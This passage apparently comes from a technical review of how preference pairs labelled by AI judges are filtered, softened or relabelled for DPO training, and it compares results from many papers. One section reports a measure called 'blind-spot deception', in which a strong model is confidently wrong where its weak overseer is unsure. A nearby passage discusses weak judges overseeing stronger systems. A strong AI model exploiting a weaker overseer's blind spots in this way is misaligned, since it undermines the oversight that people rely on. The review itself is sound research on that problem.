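Chang and colleagues measured something close to this while building labelled pairs for testing AI judges of customer-service agents. They instructed an agent to behave badly, acceptably or well on one criterion. They then paired records of the same task from different levels and labelled the one produced under the better instruction as the winner. Two language models, with 3 and 5 billion active parameters, compared the records in each pair, and the filter dropped the pair if either model disagreed with the label.

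This is a direct test of filtering, but of a different kind of filter. It relies on agreement with an existing label instead of the size of a margin, and nobody trained a policy on the surviving pairs. Three people judged each of 150 pairs, 50 for each criterion:

| Criterion | Pairs kept out of 50 | Labels matching the human majority, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness | 42 | 90% | 93% |
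| Task resolution | 36 | 68% | 78% |
| Clarity of communication | 26 | 62% | 81% |

Before filtering, each criterion made up a third of the pairs. Afterwards, friendliness made up 40% and clarity 25%. The same removals that made the dataset less balanced also improved its labels. Most of the clarity pairs were rightly dropped, since the human majority had agreed with the label on only 10 of the 24 removed.

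The filter also kept a larger share of the pairs with a wide gap in behaviour. Of the 1,673 pairs that Chang and colleagues generated, it kept 72% of those comparing good behaviour with bad, 57% of those comparing good with acceptable, and 53% of those comparing acceptable with bad. Such data would give a policy relatively few examples of how to turn an acceptable answer into a good one.

Generating replacements restored most of the balance between criteria. Chang and colleagues made up to two new attempts at each task whose pair they had dropped, and ended up with 355 pairs for friendliness, 329 for task resolution and 316 for clarity. Even with similar counts, the replacements may not cover the same kinds of clarity problem as the pairs they replaced.

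Chang and colleagues conclude that the filter removed pairs on which the annotators were split, but their figures support this only weakly. Agreement among the annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose only from 0.35 before filtering to 0.38 afterwards. The annotators' average confidence in their choices, rated from 0 to 2, barely changed, from 1.49 to 1.51, so the filter didn't simply remove the pairs that people found hard. The share of labels that matched the majority's choice rose much more, from 73% to 85%, which suggests that the filter mainly removed pairs whose labels most of the annotators thought were wrong.

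The second language model added little. It removed another 10 of the annotated pairs, but the human majority had agreed with the label on 8 of them.

When people disagree, filtering can remove a minority's preference from the data. Suppose 60% of people prefer a warm birthday greeting and 40% prefer a funny one. If a different person labelled each such pair, the funny greeting would win 40% of the time, and the policy could learn that both are welcome. An accurate AI judge would score the two closely, so a margin filter would drop every such pair.

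But leaving the pairs in would not help the minority, because the judge labels every such pair the same way and the policy would learn a near-certain preference for the warm greeting. If the pairs are filtered out, they don't directly train the policy toward either greeting, so it may keep whatever mix it started with. Filtering therefore loses the minority preference that human labels would have included, but it also removes the judge's exaggeration of the majority preference.

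Filtering helps smaller minorities less. If 95% of people want a brisk tone and 5% want a gentle one, an accurate judge confidently picks the brisk tone every time, and the filter keeps those pairs. The study by Chang and colleagues can't show whose preferences a filter would drop in practice, because all six annotators were software engineers or computer science researchers at the same company, and four of them were interns.

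The judge's training data also affects which values the policy learns. Afzali and colleagues trained the judge, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on different mixtures of harmlessness and helpfulness pairs, then used it to label an evenly balanced set of pairs for the policy, Qwen2.5-7B. They trained the policy either with reweighting or with Tao and Li's method, which weights all labels equally. The table shows gold reward accuracy.

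| Judge's training pairs | Harmlessness, reweighted | Harmlessness, equal weights | Helpfulness, reweighted | Helpfulness, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half harmlessness, half helpfulness | 60.5% | 57.1% | 63.6% | 58.9% |
| 80% harmlessness | 61.6% | 59.3% | 60.5% | 54.8% |
| 80% helpfulness | 56.1% | 52.2% | 67.1% | 62.4% |

The policy got better at whichever of the two the judge had seen more of and worse at the other, even though its own training prompts stayed balanced. Afzali and colleagues say the equal-weight method is much more sensitive to the imbalance, but the differences between the methods are small. Helpfulness, for example, varied by 6.6 points with reweighting and by 7.6 with equal weights.

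They did not try filtering. A filter might add to the imbalance if the judge is more confident on the kind of pair it handles better. They did find that confidence can depend on the dataset. They trained a separate OPT-125M judge on each of five datasets, and the judge for UltraFeedback had a noticeably different distribution of confidence from the other four. Applying one threshold to several pooled datasets may therefore keep a much larger share of one than of another.

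### Strong preferences between equally good responses

When DPO trains only on clear pairs, it always pushes the chosen and rejected responses further apart. Without ties in the data, the policy gets no examples of two responses it should treat alike.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, tested what happens when developers leave out ties. They note that this is common, and that Llama 3's developers, for instance, discarded pairs with similar responses. Their main experiment used BLOOMZ, a 7-billion-parameter model, to translate Chinese into English. They sampled 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a human one. The highest- and lowest-scoring translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied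 pair.

They then trained one policy on the roughly 16,000 clear pairs and another on these plus about as many tied pairs, treating the slightly higher-scoring translation in each tie as the winner. Comparing the two policies tests filtering itself, but BLEURT is not a weak judge, because it has access to a correct translation and the policy doesn't.

Filtering improved the translations. The policy trained only on clear pairs also did best in French-to-English translation and in summarising Reddit posts with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. For the summaries, the pair with the smallest implicit margin for each post counted as the tie. Adding ties to ordinary DPO worsened the results in all three tasks but kept the policy closer to its reference model.

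The drawback of filtering appeared in tests of the Chinese-to-English policies on new pairs of translations. On tied pairs, the policy trained only on clear pairs almost always gave a preference probability near 0 or near 1. It favoured the higher-scoring translation about as often as the other, so the average implicit margin was close to 0 and the problem shows only in the spread of the margins.

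To reduce this, Chen and colleagues changed the loss so that a tie is a possible outcome. They tried two formulas from statistics. The first, which Rao and Kupper published in 1967, assumes that a judge declares a tie when the difference is too small to perceive:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma(d - \alpha), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = (e^{2\alpha} - 1)\,\sigma(d - \alpha)\,\sigma(-d - \alpha)$$

Here $d$ is the policy's implicit margin and $\alpha$ is the threshold of perception. Chen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to about 1.1, so that two equally good responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. At a margin of 3, the better response wins 87% of the time, ties 11% and loses 2%.

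Training raises the probability of a win for clear pairs, as in DPO, and the probability of a tie for tied pairs. A tie is most probable when the margin is 0. Unlike ordinary DPO, this loss therefore pushes the margin back toward 0 if the policy has come to favor one of two tied translations.

The second formula, published by Davidson in 1970, is similar, but its odds of a win versus a loss depend only on the two responses' strengths, as in the Bradley–Terry model. It makes ties between unequal responses more likely. At a margin of 3, it gives a 67% chance of a win and a 30% chance of a tie.

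The table shows the implicit margins on new pairs with DPO's $\beta$ set to 0.1.

| Training | Average margin on clear pairs | Standard deviation on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 8.2 | 13.2 |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Rao–Kupper loss, clear and tied pairs | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Davidson loss, clear and tied pairs | 4.6 | 2.0 |

Adding ties to ordinary DPO mainly shrank the margins on both tied and clear pairs, in about the same proportion. The tie-aware losses separated the two kinds of pair better. After training with the Rao–Kupper loss, a margin one standard deviation from zero on a tied pair corresponds to a 79% preference for one response, compared with more than 99.9% after training only on clear pairs.

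Chen and colleagues also used the Rao–Kupper formula to classify new pairs as clear or tied. The policy trained only on clear pairs identified 87% of the clear pairs but only 33% of the ties. The policy trained with the Rao–Kupper loss identified 75% of the clear pairs and 72% of the ties.

The tie-aware losses matched the translation and summary quality of DPO on clear pairs alone, while keeping the policy closer to its reference model. Dropping ties was better than treating them as wins and losses, but not necessary for good results. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because adding ties to the translation data doubled the number of pairs.

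The extreme preferences do not necessarily make the output worse, because a policy that always produces one of two equally good translations still translates well. It may lose variety, which Chen and colleagues did not measure, and its probabilities no longer show which choices are arbitrary. A tie-aware loss also carries a risk when the judge is weak. The judge may score a sound proof and a faulty one almost equally, and the loss would then train the policy to treat them as equally good.

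Leaving out ties can also exaggerate preferences in human data. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) examines how many votes it takes to establish which of two models people prefer. Lee drops tied votes in the main analysis and describes this as a best case. Methods that counted the ties produced smaller estimated gaps and raised the number of votes needed. The ties were concentrated in comparisons where the gap was already small.

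Suppose, for example, that 40 people prefer model A, 30 prefer model B and 30 call it a tie. A's share is 55% if each tie counts as half a vote for each model, and 57% if ties are dropped. Dropping them therefore raises A's lead over an even split from 5 points to about 7. In general, dropping ties divides the lead by the share of votes that were not ties, so it exaggerates the lead most in close comparisons, which have the most ties. Lee did not study AI judges or training, so the result only suggests what a policy might learn from filtered pairs.

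### Pairs on which the judge gives no guidance

The policy depends on the easy-to-hard generalization described earlier for the kinds of pairs that a filter removes. This may work well, or the policy may become confidently wrong on those kinds of pairs, where the judge can't correct it.

In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) measured how often strong models make such errors. They trained a weak Llama model on human-labelled pairs, had it relabel a second set, and trained a strong Llama model on the new labels. They then tested both models on a third set with human labels.

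Each model's confidence was computed from the likelihood it assigned to each of the two responses, per word or word fragment. The strong model counted as confidently wrong if it gave the human-preferred response a probability below 25%, and the weak model counted as unsure if it gave that response a probability between 25% and 75%. The table shows the share of the strong model's errors that met both conditions. Imitation means fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone.

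| Weak model's training | Strong model's training | PKU-SafeRLHF | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Imitation | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| Imitation | Reinforcement learning | 1.9% | 16.2% |
| Reinforcement learning | Imitation | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 45.7% | 7.3% |

Osooli and colleagues call this share "blind-spot deception", but like the similar score described earlier, it isn't evidence of intent. It ranged from almost none of the errors to nearly half. When the strong model was trained by reinforcement, the weak judge trained by reinforcement was worse on PKU-SafeRLHF, while the one trained by imitation was worse on HH-RLHF. No way of training the judge was safer on both datasets.

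Osooli and colleagues found that the share was highest when the strong model's confidence varied most from pair to pair, with a rank correlation of 0.93 over the eight settings. They suggest using this variation as a warning sign. But the correlation comes partly from how the share is measured. In the first setting, the strong model's confidence had a standard deviation of only 0.12, so the model could rarely be confident enough to count. In the setting with the highest share, the standard deviation was 0.30.

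The strong models in these experiments trained on all the weak model's labels, unfiltered, and some still became confidently wrong where the weak model was unsure. Keeping uncertain labels therefore does not always prevent this kind of error. It is still unknown whether removing them makes it more common. In the closest test, Yang, Shen and colleagues tried an idealised filter, and it did not lower the share of mistakes in the judge's weak areas.

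If the judge is biased, the filter may also keep pairs that it should remove. When the judge with the one-point length bonus can't detect any difference in quality between two proofs, its margin is just the bonus plus random error. The filter keeps 52% of such pairs, close to the 58% it keeps overall, and the judge labels the longer proof as the winner in 96% of those kept. Training on these pairs therefore pushes the policy towards longer proofs, even though the judge couldn't tell which proof was better.

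### Whether unfiltered labels are less biased

A judge's labels can be biased even if the uncertain pairs are kept. In the length example, the longer response wins 76% of all pairs before filtering, when it should win half. The uncertain pairs are less biased than the confident ones, so removing them raises that figure, but they also contain far more wrong labels. Random errors in those labels also cause the shrinkage that Deng and colleagues describe.

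In a relevant experiment, Afzali and colleagues deliberately corrupted the judge's training data. They trained the judge, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on helpfulness pairs mixed with a growing share of harmlessness pairs whose labels were reversed to favour the harmful reply. They chose harmlessness pairs with a large difference in reward, which gave the judge a clear but wrong pattern to learn. The judge then labelled new pairs of both kinds for the policy, Qwen2.5-7B. The table shows the policy's gold reward accuracy on harmlessness prompts.

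| Share of corrupted pairs | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighted labels | 69.3% | 67.1% | 65.7% | 65.1% |
| Equal weights | 70.1% | 66.0% | 64.7% | 62.2% |

Both policies got worse as the corruption increased. The equal-weight policy lost 7.9 points between the lowest and highest levels, while the reweighted one lost 4.2. Emphasising the confident labels didn't amplify the corruption here and may have reduced its effect, although the length example might lead one to expect amplification. At the lowest level, though, the equal-weight policy was slightly ahead.

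In both this comparison and the test with unbalanced data, the equal-weight results come from Tao and Li's method, which also trains the judge differently. Judges trained that way agreed with people much less often in Afzali and colleagues' other experiments, so a worse judge, rather than the missing weights, may have caused the greater damage. Training both policies on the same judge's labels would separate the two explanations. Adding a third policy, trained only on that judge's most confident labels, would test filtering directly.

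## What can be done with uncertain pairs instead of dropping them?

A pair that the judge labels with 52% confidence doesn't have to be either discarded or treated as certain. The policy can train towards the 52% itself, aim for a smaller gap between the two responses, or learn from the chosen response alone. Developers can also send the pair to a better judge. (Confidence weights and tie-aware losses, both described earlier, are further options.)

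The table shows how strongly each method's first training step pushes apart the two responses in a 52% pair (score margin 0.08) and in a 95% pair (score margin 2.94).

| Method | 52% pair | 95% pair |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Margin filtering | Removed | 0.50 |
| Judge's probability as the target | 0.02, falling to 0 at an implicit margin of 0.08 | 0.45, falling to 0 at an implicit margin of 2.94 |
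| Judge's margin as a required gap | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| MixDPO | Policy imitates the chosen response | 0.50 |
| Selective relabelling | 0.50, with a better judge's label | 0.50 |

The clear pair has over 20 times the initial effect of the uncertain one when the judge's probability is the target, but less than twice the effect when a gap is required.

### Training towards the judge's probability

A probability used as a training target is called a soft label. The loss for one pair becomes

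$$-\big[p\log\sigma(d) + (1-p)\log\sigma(-d)\big],$$

where $p$ is the judge's probability that the chosen response is better and $d$ is the policy's implicit margin. If $p$ is 1, this is ordinary DPO. Otherwise the loss is lowest when $\sigma(d)$ equals $p$, so training stops widening the gap once the policy's preference matches the judge's.

*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) computes the target from ratings as $p = \sigma(\gamma m)$, where $m$ is the difference between the two ratings and $\gamma$ is a scaling factor. A one-point difference gives a target of 62% if $\gamma$ is 0.5 and 90% if it is 2.2. The paper tunes $\gamma$ for validation accuracy, which doesn't guarantee that the probabilities are correct.

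The 7-billion-parameter Gemma was trained on two datasets, UltraFeedback and SHP. GPT-4, a far stronger model than Gemma, had rated the responses in UltraFeedback. In SHP, a collection of Reddit answers, the margins came from users' votes. GPT-4 then scored the trained models out of 10 on MT-Bench.

| Training | UltraFeedback | SHP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.84 | 6.84 |
| DPO on all pairs | 7.40 | 6.49 |
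| DPO after filtering, best threshold | 7.07 | 7.08 |
| Soft labels on all pairs | 7.53 | 7.23 |

Soft labels did best on both datasets, while filtering helped with the noisy Reddit votes and hurt with GPT-4's ratings in UltraFeedback. The UltraFeedback results are hard to interpret because removing only the 6% of pairs with tied ratings lowered the score more (to 6.93) than removing 65% of the pairs did (to 7.07). Variation between runs may explain this. If so, the 0.13-point lead of soft labels over DPO is weak evidence that they work better.

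Kim and colleagues also tried giving every UltraFeedback pair the same softened target, which scored 7.12, worse than ordinary DPO. Softening the labels was therefore not enough without matching them to the margins. The soft-label policy was also better calibrated than DPO, with a calibration error of 0.10 against 0.20 on pairs from existing human preference datasets.

Soft labels are easy to get from the scores and verdict probabilities described earlier. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) notes that averaging repeated verdicts can also produce them. But a judge as overconfident as Qwen2.5-7B was on MT-Bench would give soft labels that barely differ from hard ones.

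### Requiring a larger gap for stronger preferences

Another group of losses subtracts a required gap $g$ from the implicit margin:

$$-\log\sigma(d-g)$$

If $g$ is the judge's score margin, clear pairs get a stronger push than in ordinary DPO, but the 52% pair also gets a slightly stronger one. That push weakens but never reaches zero, so an adaptive margin protects less against a judge's doubtful labels than a soft label does.

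*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, Findings of ACL 2025) sets the gap from the policy's own implicit margins. It lowers the gap for pairs with implicit margins near zero and raises it for clearer ones. A penalty keeps the gaps from differing too much, but the user must tune its strength. The labels came from ArmoRM, which is about the same size as the policies.

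Adding the method to SimPO raised the length-controlled win rate by 1.1 to 1.9 points for policies based on Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2, and by 5.7 points for Qwen2.5-7B. The three smaller gains are close to the standard error of a single win rate, about 1.4 points. For Qwen, a method that assumes the same error rate for every pair gained 5.5 points, so adjusting each pair separately added only about 0.2 points on this measure. Training took only 0.5% longer with the added method than with SimPO alone.

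A smaller gap and a softer label both weaken the gradient on an ambiguous pair, and Sun, Wu and colleagues argue that the two work alike. But their proof equates the values of the two losses rather than their gradients, and for a pair with a small positive margin the resulting formula gives a negative amount of softening. The two methods also differ later in training, because only the soft label has a point at which the gradient reaches zero.

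*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) uses annotators' judgments of which of two preferences is stronger instead of numerical ratings. An annotator might say that the preference for Canberra over Sydney is stronger than the preference for one birthday greeting over another. The method then uses the policy's current implicit margin on the greetings as the required margin for the Canberra pair. This comparison does not train the policy on the greeting pair.

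If pairs are matched at random, a pair with a stronger preference than 90% of the others will be the stronger one in about 90% of its comparisons, while a pair near the bottom almost never will be. Much of the method's effect may therefore come from training less on weak preferences, as reweighting does.

The test used a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy and 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs. GPT-4.1 judged which of two randomly matched preferences was stronger, making about two comparisons for every pair in the dataset. It called 7.9% of the comparisons ties, and on the rest it agreed with the order of the UltraFeedback scores 75.4% of the time. The method's length-controlled win rate was 11.1%, against 7.7% for DPO and 10.4% for a loss that used the score differences as gaps. The lead over DPO is clear across six training runs, but the lead over the score-difference loss is within the uncertainty.

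Training with this method took 1.24 times as long as with DPO, and making two comparisons per pair requires more calls to GPT-4.1 than having it relabel the whole dataset once.

Another version used twice as many comparisons as preferences but gave weak preferences equal representation. Trained this way on the full UltraFeedback dataset, the policy predicted 80.0% of held-out labels, compared with 71.1% for the random version, but its responses were worse, with a length-controlled win rate of 12.3% instead of 14.2%. Chittepu and colleagues suspect that the policy overfitted to noisy weak preferences.

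A newer method also allows for prompts on which preferences are generally less certain. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, use the loss

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{d-g}{q}\right),$$

where $g$ depends on how strongly the annotator preferred the chosen response and $q$, between 0.5 and 2, is a learned scale for the prompt. A larger $q$ leaves the required gap unchanged but makes the loss less sensitive to small departures from it. Learning $q$ requires training five auxiliary policies first.

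With an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy, the best version reached a length-controlled win rate of 21.6%, versus 16.4% for DPO. That version also divides each response's log-probability ratio by its length, so the gain isn't due to the uncertainty scale alone. Khorasani and colleagues caution that the scale may capture errors in the auxiliary policies as well as uncertainty in the labels.

### How a correct label can still do harm

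DPO lowers its loss by widening the difference between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, even if both fall. If the chosen response's log-probability drops by 2 and the rejected one's by 6, the difference grows by 4 and the loss falls. But the policy is now less likely to write either response, so other responses must have become more likely.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the probability of the chosen responses. In a demonstration with one prompt and single-word answers, they trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply. The label was not the problem, since the two answers meant nearly the same thing.

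This happens because a language model turns each prompt and partial response into a vector, and similar responses tend to have similar vectors. Raising the probability of one response while lowering that of a very similar one largely cancels out. The remaining update points in the direction in which the two differ, and an unrelated or opposite answer may lie further in that direction than the chosen response does.

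To find the pairs most likely to cause this, Razin and colleagues compute

$$\langle H_c, H_r\rangle - \lVert H_c\rVert^2,$$

where $H_c$ and $H_r$ are the sums of the model's vectors over the chosen and rejected responses. A higher score means that the responses are more similar to the model. The effect can be serious. Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high scores prevented this, and did so better than adding a term to the loss that rewards imitating the chosen response.

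This supports filtering by similarity, which differs from filtering by the judge's margin. Two proofs can be nearly identical but differ greatly in quality because one contains a false step, while two birthday greetings can be equally good but share almost no words.

Results on UltraFeedback differ on whether responses with closer ratings also tend to be more similar. Kim and colleagues found that similarity fell as the rating gap grew, though with wide variation. Pang and colleagues measured similarity with a different model and found the opposite, which they attributed to the model's limitations. It is therefore unclear whether filtering out pairs with small margins removes many of the pairs that cause displacement.

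### MixDPO: imitation for the close pairs

Pang and colleagues nevertheless give displacement as their main reason for treating small-margin pairs differently. To test how useful such pairs are for ordinary DPO, they first divided UltraFeedback into three bands by the difference in ratings, drew 5,000 pairs at random from each, and trained Llama-3-8B separately on each set. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were highest for the policy trained on the pairs with the largest rating differences and lowest for the one trained on the pairs with the smallest. Training on the small-margin pairs also produced a higher training loss and smaller implicit margins.

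The bands were equal in size, so the amount of data can't explain the result. Possible explanations include wrong labels, displacement, and near-ties that provide nothing to learn from.

Their method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs from clear to close and trains in two stages. The policy first learns from the clear pairs with DPO. It then goes through the close pairs, but only imitates their chosen responses, which is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. For a rating difference of $m$ the loss is

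$$
\mathcal{L} =
\begin{cases}
-\log\sigma(d) & \text{if } m \ge 0.5\\[4pt]
-\dfrac{1}{T}\displaystyle\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_{c,t}\mid x, y_{c,<t}) & \text{if } m < 0.5
\end{cases}
$$

The second line averages over the $T$ words or word fragments of the chosen response $y_c$. It leaves out the rejected response, so training doesn't push the policy away from an answer nearly identical to the chosen one. The threshold of 0.5 marked 7,387 pairs as difficult, about 12% of UltraFeedback.

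The table compares MixDPO with DPO on all pairs and with SelectiveDPO, an existing filter. SelectiveDPO drops pairs on which separately trained models have a high DPO loss, rather than using the judge's margin. GPT-4.1 graded all the benchmarks, and the Arena-Hard figures count a tie as half a win.

| Policy and training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
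|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 31.2% | 5.94 |
| Llama-3-8B, SelectiveDPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 32.1% | 5.82 |
| Llama-3-8B, MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 26.3% | 6.17 |
| Mistral-7B, DPO | 5.1% | 4.7% | 15.0% | 5.14 |
| Mistral-7B, SelectiveDPO | 3.9% | 5.5% | 16.6% | 4.98 |
| Mistral-7B, MixDPO | 7.7% | 6.7% | 20.5% | 5.55 |

MixDPO scored highest on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench with both policies. On Arena-Hard, it scored highest with Mistral but almost five points below DPO with Llama, so the gains on AlpacaEval 2 aren't a general improvement. With Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the length-controlled win rate only from 2.4% to 3.5%.

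In a more direct comparison with filtering, training either stopped after the same DPO stage or continued with imitation. Continuing notably raised Llama-3-8B's length-controlled win rate without lowering the uncorrected one much.

### Preference information or extra training?

The imitation stage uses very little preference information, because the judge only chooses which of two similarly rated responses the policy imitates, and sometimes that choice is arbitrary. In the closest pairs that Pang and colleagues print, both responses have the same rating. In one pair, the sentences differ only in using "into" or "to". Imitating the rejected response from such a pair would presumably have worked about as well, but they didn't test this.

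Extra imitation isn't helpful in itself, however. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on all of UltraFeedback's chosen responses, without any DPO, gave a length-controlled win rate of 0.3%, below the 3.7% it started with. Imitating a larger share of them after DPO also failed:

| Threshold | Pairs used for imitation | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7,387 | 14.4% |
| 1.0 | 18,653 | 6.5% |
| 1.5 | 30,653 | 3.8% |

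At a threshold of 1.0, MixDPO was already worse than plain DPO on this measure. The method discards no pairs, but it depends on a well-chosen threshold at least as much as filtering does.

The most informative test swapped the closest tenth of pairs with the next-closest tenth, so that the closest pairs went back to DPO and the policy imitated the chosen responses of the next-closest. The length-controlled win rate fell to 8.7%, slightly below plain DPO, although the amount of imitation was the same. The uncorrected rate was still 30.3%, far above DPO's 16.8%. More imitation alone therefore can't explain the length-controlled gain. The gain must also depend on which responses the policy imitates or on keeping the closest pairs out of DPO, but the test doesn't show which because it changed both.

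Length may also explain part of the gain. Pang and colleagues suggest that the imitation stage counteracts DPO's tendency towards long responses, which is consistent with the gain appearing mainly after correcting for length. A good control would run the same DPO stage, then train the model to imitate the same number of responses from another source, matched for length.

Displacement is a doubtful explanation. Three other losses designed to prevent it all gave length-controlled win rates between 4% and 5%, about half of DPO's. Removing the 10% of pairs with the highest similarity scores gave 8.1%, also below DPO. If displacement had been lowering the policy's win rate on this benchmark, at least one of these changes should have helped.

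*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also leaves close pairs for a second phase, but then gives priority to those with a margin below 0.15 so that the model learns small improvements in its reasoning steps. Both responses in a pair use the same problem-solving strategy, so a small difference between them is more likely to be real.

UltraFeedback's ratings came from models stronger than the policies. With a weak judge, training the policy to imitate the preferred response is risky. If the judge is 52% sure which of two proofs is sound, and that confidence is accurate, the policy will imitate the faulty proof in almost half of such pairs. Dropping those pairs would at least do no harm.

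### Sending uncertain pairs to a better judge

A better judge can help with the two proofs but not with two equally good greetings, so developers would ideally relabel only pairs like the proofs, even if the weak judge's margin is the same for both kinds of pair.

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) try to distinguish pairs that are unfamiliar to the reward model from pairs whose responses are close in quality. Their reward model reads both responses together and computes a preference score $g$ and a number $u$, at least 1, that grows as the pair becomes less like the model's training data. The final margin is $g/u$. A pair with $g = 3$ and $u = 3$ has the same margin, 1, as a pair with $g = 1$ and $u = 1$. Only the first goes to the stronger judge, because its higher $u$ means it is less like the training data.

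The stronger judge can be much more accurate. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where style can mislead a judge, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model was right on 46.6% of pairs, worse than guessing. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before it answers, was right on 78.9%. It is also many times slower, so Xu, Lu and colleagues use such a judge for only some pairs. With the same number of calls to the judge, sending it the unfamiliar pairs gave more accurate preferences and better policies than sending it random ones.

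People can also relabel the uncertain pairs. In *RLTHF* (2025), Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues have a language model label every pair, then train a reward model on those labels and rank the pairs by its margin. They keep the labels of pairs with large positive margins and flip the labels of those with the most negative margins, where the reward model firmly contradicts the label. People relabel pairs from the uncertain region next to the flipped ones, and the process repeats with a new reward model.

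On HH-RLHF and TL;DR, this approach matched the accuracy of full human labelling with 6–7% of the human labels (3,000 to 3,500 labels for 50,000 pairs). Policies trained with DPO on the resulting data outperformed those trained on fully human-labelled data, perhaps because the process also corrected some human mistakes.

A dataset can combine relabelled pairs with soft labels. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) trains on hard labels for the pairs it sends to an evaluator and keeps a base model's probabilities as targets for the rest. This avoids treating an unchecked label with a probability of 52% as certain when the relabelling budget runs out.

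Relabelling works only if the first judge is uncertain about the pairs it gets wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) requires this of any judge that is weaker than the system it oversees, and notes that language models report their uncertainty unreliably. If a judge confidently prefers longer responses, the pairs it mislabels for that reason will never be relabelled. Training a reward model on its labels may not expose the bias either, because the reward model can learn the same preference. Relabelling a small random sample of confident pairs with the better judge would help to detect the bias.

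### What each method needs

The methods differ in what they demand from the judge and in what the user has to set or pay for.

| Method | Information needed | Setting to choose | Main extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels (Kim and colleagues) | Calibrated probabilities, or ratings to convert | Scale $\gamma$ | Almost none |
| Gaps from the policy (Sun, Wu and colleagues) | Hard labels only | Strength of the penalty | 0.5–0.7% more training time |
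| Comparing preferences (Chittepu and colleagues) | Which of two preferences is stronger | Sampling method and largest gap | About two comparisons per pair, 24% more training time |
| Prompt-specific scale (Khorasani and colleagues) | Strength of each preference | Size of the gaps | Five auxiliary policies |
| MixDPO (Pang and colleagues) | Ratings that identify the closest pairs | Threshold | Almost none |
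| Relabelling by a stronger model (Xu, Lu and colleagues) | A measure of unfamiliarity and a second judge | Threshold | Calls to the stronger model |
| Relabelling by people (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues) | A reward model and human labels | Boundaries between regions | Human labels for 6–7% of pairs |

Soft labels depend most on the accuracy of the judge's probabilities, since every training target is based on them. MixDPO and relabelling need only a ranking that separates the doubtful pairs from the rest, which a badly calibrated judge may still provide. A small set of trusted labels can be used to check how often the judge is right when it reports 52% or 95% confidence, or to set the uncertainty threshold for relabelling. *HyPAC* (2026) sets such a threshold for labelling tasks in general, much as SCOPE does, and sends everything above it to an expert.
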